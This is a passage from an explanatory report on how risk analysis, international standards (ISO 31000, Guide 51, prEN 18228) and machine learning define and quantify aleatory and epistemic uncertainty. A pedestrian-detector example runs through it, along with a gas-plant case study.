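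The risk researchers Mosleh and Bier argued that a probability becomes uncertain when it depends on an uncertain condition. Aven replies that the assessor should average over the condition. For the car whose owner may drive only at night or only by day, averaging gives a 1.2% probability of missing the next pedestrian. The assessor is uncertain about the owner's habits, which are observable, but not about the 1.2%.

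Aven applies the same reasoning to models. If an assessor uses a model to calculate a probability, the model is part of *K*, and the probability is conditional on it. Aven thinks analysts should improve a model that is not good enough for its purpose rather than try to quantify its inaccuracy. This keeps the calculation simple, but a crude model can then produce a probability as definite as one from an excellent model.

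Aven and Eidesen acknowledge that two equal probabilities can be based on very different knowledge, but they answer that the difference will often show up when an assessor considers several similar events together, as it did for the fair coin and the bent one. It also shows up in the number of misses the detector makes over 10,000 encounters, which has a standard deviation of 37 when the miss rate is estimated and 11 when it is known.

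The predictive distribution still doesn't show how much of that spread the assessor could remove by learning more. Didier Dubois raised this objection, and Aven and Zio accept it where analysts can justify a frequency probability. In that case, they write, analysts should supplement predictive distributions with a description of their uncertainty about the frequency. They consider frequencies justified for a die and meaningless for a terrorist attack, with an explosion at a process plant in between. A detector that will encounter thousands of pedestrians under roughly stable conditions is closer to the die, so even by Aven's own criterion, the assessor has good reason to report both the predicted number of misses and the uncertainty about the miss rate.

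### Both approaches on one gas plant

Aven compared the approaches on a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, which neighbours living less than a kilometre away had opposed. In the predictive version, the analysts give a gas release a probability of 0.005. The released gas ignites at once with a probability of 0.3, which in this model kills no one outside the plant. If it does not ignite at once, it ignites later with a probability of 0.2, causing either a fire that kills 5 people or an explosion that kills 10. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.07% chance of any deaths, made up of 0.028% for 5 deaths and 0.042% for 10.

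In the probability-of-frequency version, the analysts treat each of these inputs as an unknown frequency. They consider all release frequencies between 0.003 and 0.007 equally likely, and do the same for the values within each ignition frequency's range. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this 1,000 times. The frequency of a fatal accident falls between 0.04% and 0.07% with a probability of 44%, and almost all the results lie between 0.02% and 0.16%. The average implied by the input ranges is again 0.07%.

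Aven recommends the predictive version for this plant because it is simpler and because the analysis supports a decision at one particular time. Aven accepts that the other version could be the better choice for a plant already in operation, where new data arrive and analysts need a consistent way to update their probabilities. A detector's manufacturer could also collect new data, by checking samples of footage every month, which is another reason to keep a miss rate in the analysis of a detector.

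### Events, consequences, probabilities, uncertainties and knowledge

Aven separates risk from its description. Risk consists of events (*A*), their consequences (*C*) and the uncertainty (*U*) about whether the events will occur and what the consequences will be. A description of risk, written (*A*, *C*, *P*, *U*, *K*), adds the assessor's knowledge-based probabilities (*P*) and the background knowledge (*K*) they are based on.

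For the detector, *A* could be a failure to detect a pedestrian in the car's path, and *C* the resulting injuries. *U* is the uncertainty about how often this will happen and how badly people will be hurt. *P* includes the 90% probability that there will be between 75 and 195 misses, and *K* includes the test record, the uniform prior and the assumption that the streets resemble the test. The calculation so far does not cover *C*, because a miss leads to an injury only if the driver and the car's other safety systems also fail to prevent the injury.

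Aven regards probability as an imperfect tool for expressing uncertainty, which is why *U* is listed beside *P*. Aven's example is the divers who worked on offshore oil projects in the 1970s. An analyst at the time might have given a diver a 1% probability of later health problems, since there were no strong signs of danger. Many divers did develop severe problems. The 1% may have been a fair summary of what was known, but no one could have learned from it how poorly doctors understood the effects of diving.

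The gas plant shows how much can depend on *K*. The actual risk studies assumed that if a passing ship struck a gas tanker at the quay, sparks from the collision would ignite the gas immediately, so the analysts saw no need to study how a cloud of unburnt gas might drift towards the public. Jan Erik Vinnem, a safety researcher whose criticism Aven cites, found no explanation of how such cold, heavy gas would ignite immediately. Vinnem also pointed out that the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56 when engineers updated the initial study with design details. The plant's operator had nevertheless used the calculated probabilities to conclude that the risk was acceptable, and the main report did not mention uncertainty.

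### Strength of knowledge

A probability does not show how good the knowledge behind it is, so Aven and several co-authors recommend reporting a separate judgement of that knowledge. *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (Flage and Aven) gave criteria for classifying uncertainty as significant, moderate or minor. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues) later used the same criteria to classify knowledge as weak, medium or strong.

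| What the assessor judges | Weak knowledge (any one is enough) | Strong knowledge (all are required) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | They simplify strongly | They are very reasonable |
| Data | Missing or unreliable | Plentiful and reliable |
| Experts | They disagree | They broadly agree |
| Understanding | Poor, with no models or models that predict badly | Good, with models that predict accurately enough |

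Everything in between counts as medium, such as a process that scientists understand well but the analyst has represented with a crude model.

Assuming unchanged conditions is a strong simplification if the detector was tested only in daylight and the car will also drive at night. The knowledge behind the prediction is then weak, however many pedestrians the test included. The assumption is much more reasonable if the detector will operate on a daytime shuttle bus along the same streets. The assessor might calculate 130 misses, with the same interval, in both cases, so someone deciding whether to approve the detector would also want to know which case applies.

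Weak support for an assumption matters only if the conclusion depends on that assumption, so Flage and Aven combine their judgement of the support with a sensitivity analysis. They call sensitivity significant if a relatively small change in an input would alter the conclusion, for instance by pushing the result over an acceptance limit, and minor if only an unrealistically large change would do so. Few engineers would defend the detector's uniform prior, but replacing it changes the expected number of misses by only about 5. With the day and night rates given earlier, shifting a tenth of all driving from day to night adds 35 expected misses. The assessor should therefore spend more effort finding out when people will drive than choosing a prior.

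Flage and colleagues also suggest a small risk assessment for each important assumption. For the gas plant, an analyst would ask how likely the gas is to ignite after 30 seconds instead of at once, and how many more deaths to expect if it does. Assumptions that are both poorly supported and influential then get the most attention.

The grades depend on the analyst's judgement, as Flage and Aven acknowledge, and two analysts may disagree about what counts as a "very reasonable" assumption. One failed criterion is enough for a weak grade, so a new technology will often get one however carefully people have tested it. The method also has no formula for combining the grade with the probability, so a decision-maker who learns that the detector will probably miss fewer than 195 pedestrians, but that the knowledge behind this is weak, must decide how much extra caution to take.

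### When a single probability is too precise

Critics of single probabilities want the calculation itself, and not only a written warning, to show that the assessor knows little. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between physical variability and missing information. In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) object that simulations that draw unknown frequencies at random, like the one for the gas plant, often require assumptions that nobody can justify. *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) accepts such simulations for variability but argues that they cannot handle partial ignorance if probability means frequency.

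At the gas plant, for example, if the analysts know only the ranges of the inputs, the frequency of a fatal accident could be anywhere from 0.018% to 0.168%. The simulation put 72% of the probability between 0.04% and 0.10% because it treated all values in each range as equally likely and drew the inputs independently, so that extreme values rarely coincided. Knowing only the ranges does not justify either assumption.

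Interval probabilities are the simplest alternative. If the assessor knows nothing about when the car will drive, the probability of missing the next pedestrian lies between the daytime rate of 0.5% and the nighttime rate of 4%. Flage and colleagues note that experts may agree on such an interval even when they can't agree on a distribution for the unknown condition.

A probability box extends the idea to a whole distribution, using two curves to bound the probability that a quantity will be at or below each possible value. Suppose that between 10% and 30% of the car's encounters will occur at night. The expected number of misses in 10,000 encounters is then between 85 and 155. The probability of at most 150 misses is between about 36% and nearly 100%, and the probability of at most 170 is at least 89%. The distance between the curves reflects the assessor's uncertainty about the share of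 night encounters, while the slope of each curve reflects random variation for a given share. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, the box would be so wide that the probability of at most 150 misses could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

In evidence theory, an assessor can give weight to a statement without giving the remaining weight to its opposite. Flage and colleagues repeat a comparison by Glenn Shafer, one of the theory's founders, who likened the strength of evidence to the reliability of a witness. Suppose an engineer who has a 70% chance of being reliable says the detector's miss rate is below 2%. The assessor's belief in the statement is 0.7. Belief in the opposite is 0, because an unreliable engineer may still happen to be right. The other 0.3 stays uncommitted, so on one reading the probability of a rate below 2% lies between 0.7 and 1. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues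 (2003) show in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* that analysts can always convert a probability box into a set of weighted intervals, as used in evidence theory, and back, although several sets of intervals may correspond to the same box.

Aven replies, in the paper with Flage and colleagues, that intervals may replace one arbitrary number with two. An assessor who finds it hard to justify a probability of 0.3 may find it just as hard to justify a range from 0.2 to 0.5. The range is also difficult to interpret. It means that the assessor considers the event more likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of five, but less likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of two, and declines to be more specific. Flage and colleagues report that assessors need a lot of training to think this way.

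Aven and Zio add that decision-makers may want a more definite judgment than an interval. In a study of a nuclear reactor's backup shutdown system, analysts described some component failure rates with probability distributions and others with possibility distributions, which give only upper and lower limits on probability. They could conclude only that the system's failure rate had a probability between 0.214 and 0.608 of being at most 1%. A decision-maker who has hired experts may reasonably ask what they believe within that range.

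This reply is weaker when the limits come from facts. The range of 0.5% to 4% for the detector follows from its measured performance by day and at night, and a single probability would require a guess about the driver. Flage and colleagues recommend giving single probabilities with a description of the background knowledge, and adding intervals when the form of the available information supports them. They reject the view that "probability is perfect", at least when the analyst and the decision-maker are different people, because the decision-maker may have no reason to share the analyst's beliefs.

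Single probabilities are still the most common in practice. Kutej and Rass found that probabilistic methods are used more than any other kind in risk management. They left probability boxes and interval probabilities out of their main classification because they only partly fit its focus on methods in everyday use.

### Does a risk analysis predict anything?

Goerlandt and Reniers (2018), in *Prediction in a risk analysis context*, ask whether, and in what sense, risk analyses can be called predictive. They compare the probability-of-frequency approach, in which an analysis estimates an underlying true risk, with an "uncertainty perspective", in which it describes an assessor's judgements and doubts. They conclude that the uncertainty perspective is generally more suitable for practical work. Their conclusion supports Aven's view that a risk analysis does not measure an objective risk, but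 it raises the question of what a "predictive" approach achieves if its results describe the assessor's judgement.

How uncertainty is expressed in observable quantities depends on how often the event occurs. The gas plant's 0.07% probability of a fatal accident is almost impossible to check, because if no one dies, that outcome fits a probability of 0.7% nearly as well.

The detector's prediction is much easier to test if someone reviews the footage. The assessor gave 250 or more misses a probability of less than 1%, so a count of 250 would be strong evidence that some of the background knowledge was wrong, perhaps the assumption that conditions would stay the same. One count is not enough to tell whether the assessor's intervals are generally too narrow. The assessor can check this by making such predictions for many detectors and seeing whether about nine in ten of the 90% intervals contain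 the number of misses that reviewers later count.

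## How do international risk management standards define uncertainty?

Companies often take their definitions of risk from standards rather than research papers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of these standards. Some of their documents define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while others define it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. AI standards have drawn on both definitions.

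### Uncertainty as missing information

ISO 31000 provides guidelines for managing risk in organisations in any industry. Its current edition (ISO, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from the expected and can be good or bad. ISO 31000 doesn't define "uncertainty", but a separate vocabulary, ISO 31073 (ISO, 2022), defines it as a "state, even partial, of deficiency of information related to understanding or knowledge". According to a note in the vocabulary, uncertainty is the root source of risk and includes any lack of information that matters to the objectives.

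Suppose the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector aims for at most 200 misses in the next 10,000 encounters. After 12 misses in the test of 1,000, the assessor expects about 130 misses and puts the probability of more than 200 at about 4%. The assessor lacks information about the long-run miss rate, the conditions on the streets and the eventual number of misses. The risk is the effect this lack of information could have on the manufacturer's objective, which includes the possibility of far fewer than 130 misses as well as the possibility of exceeding the limit.

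"Expected" in ISO's definition could mean "forecast" or "intended". Suppose a car will drive only at night, and the assessor knows that the night miss rate is 4% and so forecasts about 400 misses. If "expected" means "forecast", 400 misses would be no deviation, and a foreseen harm would not be a risk. If it means "intended", 400 misses would be a large deviation from a target of 200. The second meaning makes more sense for safety, but ISO's notes on the definition don't specify which one applies.

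### Is a fair coin toss uncertain?

The definition of uncertainty in ISO 31073 describes missing knowledge and does not mention randomness, so read literally, it covers only epistemic uncertainty. The toss of a fair coin, where the uncertainty is aleatory, is a test of whether the definition can cover both kinds.

A fair coin toss counts as uncertain under ISO's definition, because the missing information includes the outcome of the toss. An assessor who knows that the coin is fair has all the relevant information about its long-run behaviour, but still doesn't know how it will land. If the definition covered only information about the coin, the toss would not be uncertain. That reading would absurdly imply that someone who bet their house on heads faces no risk, since ISO calls uncertainty the root source of risk.

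"Deficiency" is an odd word for aleatory uncertainty. Once a coin has landed under someone's hand, the assessor lacks information that exists, but before the toss that information may not exist anywhere. An assessor who considers randomness a feature of models can answer that the coin's exact motion will determine the result. One who believes that some events are inherently random has to call information deficient even when nobody could have it.

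The detector raises the same problem. Suppose the manufacturer knows that the miss rate in mixed use is exactly 1.2%. The expected number of misses in 10,000 encounters is 120, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the limit is 140, the manufacturer has about a 3% chance of exceeding it by chance alone. Someone who counted only missing knowledge about the detector would report no risk.

The broader reading matches Aven's predictive approach, which treats all uncertainty about the number of misses as a lack of knowledge. However, this reading does not help an assessor decide whether to run more tests. More tests would make the forecast of 130 misses more precise but would not reduce the 3% chance above.

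### Dice in IEC 31010

IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques prepared jointly with the ISO committee responsible for ISO 31000, distinguishes between types of uncertainty. IEC (2019) describes one type as the intrinsic variability of some phenomena, such as the result of throwing dice, which further research cannot reduce. Another type generally results from a lack of knowledge, and people can reduce it by gathering more data, refining models or sampling better. IEC notes that these types are sometimes called aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

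This is the definition by reducibility, which has the weaknesses already described. The IEC does not present the distinction as final, and mentions many attempts to categorise uncertainty.

It also names linguistic uncertainty, which comes from vague or ambiguous language, and decision uncertainty, which is associated with value systems, professional judgement, company values and social norms. Suppose the 1,000 pedestrians in the detector's test included 10 people pushing bicycles, and the detector missed 5 of them. If the testers decide that these people are cyclists, the record changes from 12 misses in 1,000 to 7 in 990, and the observed miss rate falls from 1.2% to 0.7%. More images would not settle the question, because the testers need to agree on what "pedestrian" means. Decision uncertainty arises over how many misses the public should have to accept.

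According to IEC, risk includes the effects of all these forms of uncertainty on objectives. Dice can therefore create risk, which supports the broader reading of ISO 31073. ISO still describes all uncertainty as a lack of information, while IEC describes only some of it that way.

IEC 31010 lists "variability in the parameters on which a decision is to be based" among its examples of uncertainty, which could describe either aleatory or epistemic uncertainty. For example, a detector's miss rate may vary between day and night, which is aleatory, but the night rate may also be a single number that nobody knows precisely, which is epistemic. An assessor who follows the standard still has to explain whether a range of miss rates represents real variation or a lack of knowledge.

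### What "likelihood" covers

ISO 31000 mostly uses "likelihood" rather than "probability" for the chance of something happening, whether people determine it "objectively or subjectively" and whether they express it in numbers or words. The term covers frequency probabilities, knowledge-based probabilities and verbal ratings such as "unlikely". ISO explains that English speakers often interpret "probability" as a narrow mathematical term, while some other languages have no separate word for "likelihood".

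Statisticians use "likelihood" differently, to mean how probable the observed data would be for each possible value of a parameter, such as the detector's long-run miss rate.

ISO's broad definition lets an organisation use whatever evidence it has. But it also lets two departments enter "1%" in the same table when one means a share of past cases and the other means an engineer's opinion. IEC 31010 defines probability as a measure of chance on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

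### Risk as probable harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51 helps committees include safety in the standards they write. ISO/IEC (2014) defines risk as the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm, which excludes good outcomes. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025, so the definition remains current.

This definition is deliberately separate from the one in ISO 31000. BSI's *ISO/IEC Guide 73:2002* (2002), an older risk management vocabulary, referred readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. A company might therefore use one definition for its business risks and the other for the safety of its products.

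Guide 51 makes the probability of harm depend on people's exposure to a hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the detector, suppose that one pedestrian in 50 is in the car's path and that, when the detector misses such a person, the driver fails to avoid a collision one time in ten. Using the predicted miss rate of 1.3%, the probability of a collision in one encounter is

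1/50 × 1.3% × 1/10 = 0.0026%,

or about 0.26 collisions per 10,000 encounters. The assessor then has to judge how badly such collisions would injure people.

| | ISO 31000 | Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for the detector | An objective, such as at most 200 misses | A harm, such as injury in a collision |
| Result for 10,000 encounters | About a 4% chance of exceeding the limit | About 0.26 collisions, with a judgement of severity |
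| Fewer misses than expected | A favourable effect | No separate place in the definition |
| The manufacturer raises its limit from 200 to 250 misses | The chance of exceeding the limit falls below 1% | The risk to pedestrians stays the same |

### Whose probability?

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines neither "probability" nor "uncertainty". The first edition defined risk using the "probable rate of occurrence" of a hazard causing harm, which sounds like a frequency. The current edition drops the word "rate" and describes risk analysis as using available information to identify hazards and estimate the risk. The word "estimate" suggests that the risk has a true value, but the guide doesn't specify whether that value is a frequency.

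An assessor who interprets the probability as a frequency doesn't know the collision rate exactly. Taking the figures for exposure and avoidance as given, the test results leave a 90% probability that the rate lies between about 0.15 and 0.39 collisions per 10,000 encounters. An assessor who interprets the probability as knowledge-based can state a single figure of 0.26 per 10,000 and need not treat it as an estimate of anything else. Both could write "0.26" in a report that follows Guide 51, but only the first would regard a range as part of the answer.

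The difference can affect whether a risk seems tolerable. In the earlier example, the car's owner will drive either only at night or only by day, with a 20% probability of night driving. The car's knowledge-based probability of missing the next pedestrian is 1.2%, but its long-run miss rate is either 4% (at night) or 0.5% (by day). If the approval limit is 2%, the car passes on the knowledge-based reading but has a 20% chance of failing on the frequency reading.

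If the manufacturer sells thousands of such cars and a fifth of their encounters take place at night, the 1.2% is also a frequency for the whole fleet, even though it isn't the rate for any one car. An assessor therefore has to specify both what the probability means and whether it applies to a single car or to the fleet.

Guide 51 describes "safe" as being protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, which leaves out unknown hazards. If nobody has noticed that the detector fails on people in reflective clothing, that failure will not be in the list of hazards or have its own probability. The calculated risk may then be low because the search for hazards was incomplete.

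The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that defining risk by probability is misplaced in security. It considers software with a flaw that can put it into a state that inevitably leads to harm. Whether this happens may depend on an attacker who chooses when and how to act, so there may be no stable frequency to estimate. A knowledge-based probability would avoid that problem, because an assessor can have a degree of belief about a single attack. But the assessor would then have to state the background knowledge behind that belief, which Guide 51's definition of risk does not include.

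### Which definition do AI standards use?

ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023) extends ISO 31000 with guidance on risk management for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 clause by clause. It takes its terms from ISO 31000, an AI vocabulary and the risk vocabulary ISO Guide 73:2009, but does not list the newer ISO 31073 as a source.

According to a note in the guide, international standards define risk in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion. The note describes the difference as whether risk includes good outcomes, but ISO 31000 and Guide 51 also differ in how they treat probability. Guide 51 makes probability one of the two parts of risk, whereas under ISO 31000 an organisation can be uncertain about meeting an objective without being able to give a probability.

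The European draft prEN 18228, written to support the EU AI Act, uses Guide 51's definition. The draft, as posted on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks faced by organisations. An annex deals with ISO 31000. The draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

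The draft also changes the definition of harm by adding interference with fundamental rights and by counting damage to property or the environment only when it can affect people's health or rights. An interference counts as harm even if it causes no further detriment. For example, reading someone's data without their consent interferes with their right to privacy.

This makes "probability of harm" harder to interpret. Suppose the detector misses wheelchair users twice as often as other pedestrians. The provider might measure that difference precisely and still not know whether a court would call it an interference with wheelchair users' rights. More testing would not resolve this legal uncertainty, and a long-run miss rate doesn't describe it. It partly resembles the linguistic and decision uncertainty in IEC 31010.

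The draft's introduction lists the probability and severity of harm as the two key components of risk. Neither indicates how well the available evidence supports the probability. The draft has a separate clause on estimating risk. It also covers testing in real-world conditions and collecting information after release, which could reduce epistemic uncertainty about the detector. DIN SPEC 92005 and ISO/IEC TS 25223 deal specifically with quantifying uncertainty in machine learning and AI.

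The draft is not yet a European standard, so its definitions could still change. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters had finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission. The European standards bodies opened their enquiry in May 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), ran its public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

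If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported in October that the EU had already published a reference to a different standard, EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI systems. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated in October 2026.

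### Criticism of ISO's definitions

In *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* (2011), Aven reviewed the 2009 vocabulary that ISO 31000 is based on and concluded that it failed in several ways to give consistent and meaningful definitions of many key concepts, including risk and probability. Aven continued this criticism in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017). ISO nevertheless kept "effect of uncertainty on objectives" as its definition of risk in 2018 and 2022.

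Like ISO, Aven includes uncertainty in the description of risk, (*A*, *C*, *P*, *U*, *K*), where it is listed separately from probability. Aven disagrees with ISO partly over the role of objectives. *On how to understand and express enterprise risk* (Aven and Aven, 2011) challenges the idea that risk should be defined in terms of meeting objectives. This matters for the detector because raising the manufacturer's limit from 200 to 250 misses makes missing the objective much less likely without making any pedestrian safer.

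ISO partly addresses this problem in its note on uncertainty, which relates objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, presumably including pedestrians. An organisation that followed the note could not exclude the danger from its risk assessment by changing its own target. It would still have to decide how to turn pedestrians' needs into an objective, which the definition doesn't explain.

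Aven and Ylönen (2019), in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, argue that the current use of standards seriously threatens progress in these fields. They want broader and more scientific forums to guide how people analyse risk. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), an association of risk specialists, has already published a rival to the standards' vocabulary, a glossary by an expert group that Aven led and that included Enrico Zio.

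Some practitioners also want ISO 31000 reformed. New Zealand Security Magazine's *ISO 31000:2018 must be reformed! Risk and resilience experts make the case* (2023) reports on a white paper by Carl Gibson, Jason Brown and Elizabeth Gibson. They acknowledge the standard's worldwide success but argue that it makes unproven claims, relies on untested assumptions and ignores much of the good research on uncertainty. They also complain that risk management increasingly consists of filling in "risk registers", or lists of risks.

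This last complaint concerns how organisations apply ISO 31000 more than how the standard defines uncertainty. The definition does not require a list, and IEC 31010 warns that a simple table of events, consequences and likelihoods cannot always capture risk. But an organisation can easily write "pedestrian missed, unlikely, severe" in a register without recording that it tested the detector only by day, and ISO's broad definition of likelihood allows such an entry.

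### The case for ISO's wording

Supporters of ISO 31000 emphasise the value of a shared vocabulary. *ISO 31000:2009—Setting a New Standard for Risk Management*, an article from the year after the first edition, describes a four-year consensus process that involved seven drafts and hundreds of risk management professionals. It presents the result as a simple way of thinking about risk that could begin to resolve the inconsistencies between existing definitions. Consensus can make people more willing to use a definition, though it doesn't make the definition coherent.

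The generality of ISO's definition also has a practical advantage. A manufacturer that wants to sell the detector in a country where it has never tested it may have no defensible miss rate for that country's streets. Under ISO's definition, this missing information is already relevant to risk, so the manufacturer can describe what it doesn't know before choosing a number. An assessor using Guide 51 would need a probability to apply its definition, and a guess could look as authoritative as an estimate from thousands of tests.

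The introduction to ISO 31073 accepts that people may need to supplement or replace its vocabulary with the terms of their own discipline. An assessor can therefore follow ISO 31000 and still report a predictive distribution, separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, and grade the strength of knowledge. This makes ISO's definition a reasonable common starting point, but an assessment that stops there is harder to defend because the reader could not tell whether more testing would reduce the uncertainty.

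ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000. *ISO/CD 31000*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives 1 March 2026 as the end of the comment period on the committee draft. ISO lists the Society for Risk Analysis, which produced the rival glossary, as a liaison organisation for the responsible committee, so the society has a formal link to the revision.

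## How does machine learning define and measure the two kinds of uncertainty?

Risk management standards mostly describe uncertainty in words, while machine learning researchers try to compute it for each output of a system. An assessor of the pedestrian detector wants to know how many people it will miss over thousands of encounters, but a machine learning method estimates the uncertainty about whether a single image shows a pedestrian and divides it into aleatory and epistemic parts.

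Machine learning researchers usually start from Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021 survey, which classifies uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Young traces the most-cited wording in deep learning to Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, who wrote in 2017 that epistemic uncertainty "can be explained away given enough data". In practice, "data" usually means more training examples. Duarte and colleagues find the field's focus on a network's weights understandable, because researchers who work with photographs of cats and dogs, or with ordinary text, know little about the process that produced their data.

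### The entropy formula

According to Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, the most widely used mathematical versions of the two definitions come from a 2017 paper by Gal and colleagues. They use entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If an event has probability *p*, its entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

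Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 1/2, as in a fair coin toss.

Suppose a developer trains several neural networks on the same images, starting each from different random weights. Researchers call such a group an ensemble, and they treat its members as a sample of the weights that the training data leave plausible. Each network gives its own probability that an image *x* shows a pedestrian. Let *y* be whether it does, and let *w* be the unknown right weights. Then

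H(*y* | *x*) = E[H(*y* | *x*, *w*)] + I(*y*; *w* | *x*)

total = aleatory + epistemic.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average probability. To get the aleatory part, the developer computes the entropy of each network's probability and averages the results. This is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the developer knew the right weights. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the output and the weights, which is how much learning the right weights would reduce the uncertainty about *y*, on average. It is 0 when all the networks give the same probability, and it grows as they disagree more. The formula has the same structure as the one that splits the variance of the number of misses, with entropy in place of variance.

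| Probabilities from two networks | Total (bits) | Aleatory (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two images have the same average probability, 0.5, and so the same total uncertainty. The networks' predictions for the first image conflict, and training on more images of that kind might settle which is closer to the truth. Both networks give the second image a probability of 0.5, and if they are right, more training will not help. A developer who can label only a few new images would therefore choose ones like the first. Researchers call this way of choosing training data active learning.

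Ensembles are one of several ways to get these numbers. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that represent uncertainty about the weights from methods that keep the weights fixed and train the network to output a measure of uncertainty directly.

The formula is a mathematical identity, but researchers disagree about whether its two terms measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named after. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the image actually shows a pedestrian, so two networks that both give 0.9 produce the same result whether they are right or wrong.

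### Rival meanings of "epistemic"

The ICLR blog post on the two terms uses a small example to show that researchers can disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty is at its highest or close to its lowest. Suppose nobody has tested the detector on people under umbrellas. One assessor has worked out that it will find either all of them or none, and thinks both are equally likely. Another thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both assessors give the detector a probability of 1/2 of finding the next such person, so both have 1 bit of total uncertainty.

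By the entropy formula, the first assessor has far more epistemic uncertainty. If the success rate is either 0 or 1, knowing the rate makes the outcome of the next encounter certain, so the full 1 bit is epistemic. For the second assessor, the outcome is still partly random under most of the possible rates. The average entropy is about 0.72 bits, which leaves about 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

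A competing approach starts from axioms about how any measure of uncertainty should behave. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) question whether entropy and mutual information are appropriate measures. Under their axioms, epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of possible models shrinks. The first assessor therefore has almost no epistemic uncertainty, having ruled out all but two success rates, while the second has the maximum because they have ruled out none.

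Each ranking is useful. Mutual information is high when the next observation will be very informative. The first assessor would learn the exact success rate from a single test with an umbrella, but the second assessor's standard deviation for the rate would only fall from 0.29 to 0.24. The axiomatic ranking reflects how many possibilities are left.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue that such axioms amount to choices about how to model and score predictions. Another axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief shifts to higher or lower values without changing its spread. Mutual information does not satisfy this axiom. If an assessor first considers all rates between 0.45 and 0.85 equally likely, and then all rates between 0.3 and 0.7, mutual information falls from about 0.043 to 0.039 bits, while a measure based on variance stays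 the same. Alamri and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring rule behind each measure. The rule behind entropy penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than errors of the same size near 1/2, while the rule behind variance penalises them equally.

Under a third definition, epistemic uncertainty increases with an input's distance from the training data, regardless of what the assessor believes about the success rate. A detector trained in a warm country would give an image of a snow-covered street a high score, even if every network in an ensemble gave the image the same probability. In the umbrella example, epistemic uncertainty would depend on how many similar images the developer had used in training.

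### When the model is too simple

Definitions of aleatory uncertainty conflict too. Suppose that half of the blurred shapes in a set of images are tall and half are short, and that 90% of the tall ones and 10% of the short ones are pedestrians. The images show each shape's height, but the developer has chosen a type of model too simple to use it. After enough training, every such model will give every shape a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian. The entropy formula then yields 1 bit of aleatory uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that used height would have 0.47 bits of aleatory uncertainty, so the other 0.53 bits came from the developer's choice of model.

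The ICLR blog post calls this "model bias" and describes two ways to classify it. Some researchers define aleatory uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain in the best model of the chosen type after unlimited training, which includes the bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that choosing a more powerful type of model can also reduce uncertainty, which would make the bias epistemic. This disagreement affects any method that computes epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatory part from the total.

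Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) take the second view in a position paper, *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*. They argue that widely used methods ignore bias, and so overestimate aleatory uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. To test this, they drew many datasets from a known artificial process and retrained models on them, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The methods captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of their bias.

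This error can lead a manufacturer to stop improving the software and buy a better camera, because the detector's remaining uncertainty has been reported as aleatory. But in the example of the blurred shapes, the camera already records what the detector needs.

### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues think these conflicts arise because researchers use two words for too many quantities. They find that "aleatory" can refer to the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, or the average entropy of the current models. These can all differ. For example, if careful staff label the detector's training images and careless staff label its test images, the test data will contain more randomness than the training data. "Epistemic" can similarly refer to how much unlimited training would reduce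 the uncertainty in a prediction, how uncertain the weights are, or the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. A network can have very uncertain weights and still make a stable prediction, because many combinations of weights give the same output.

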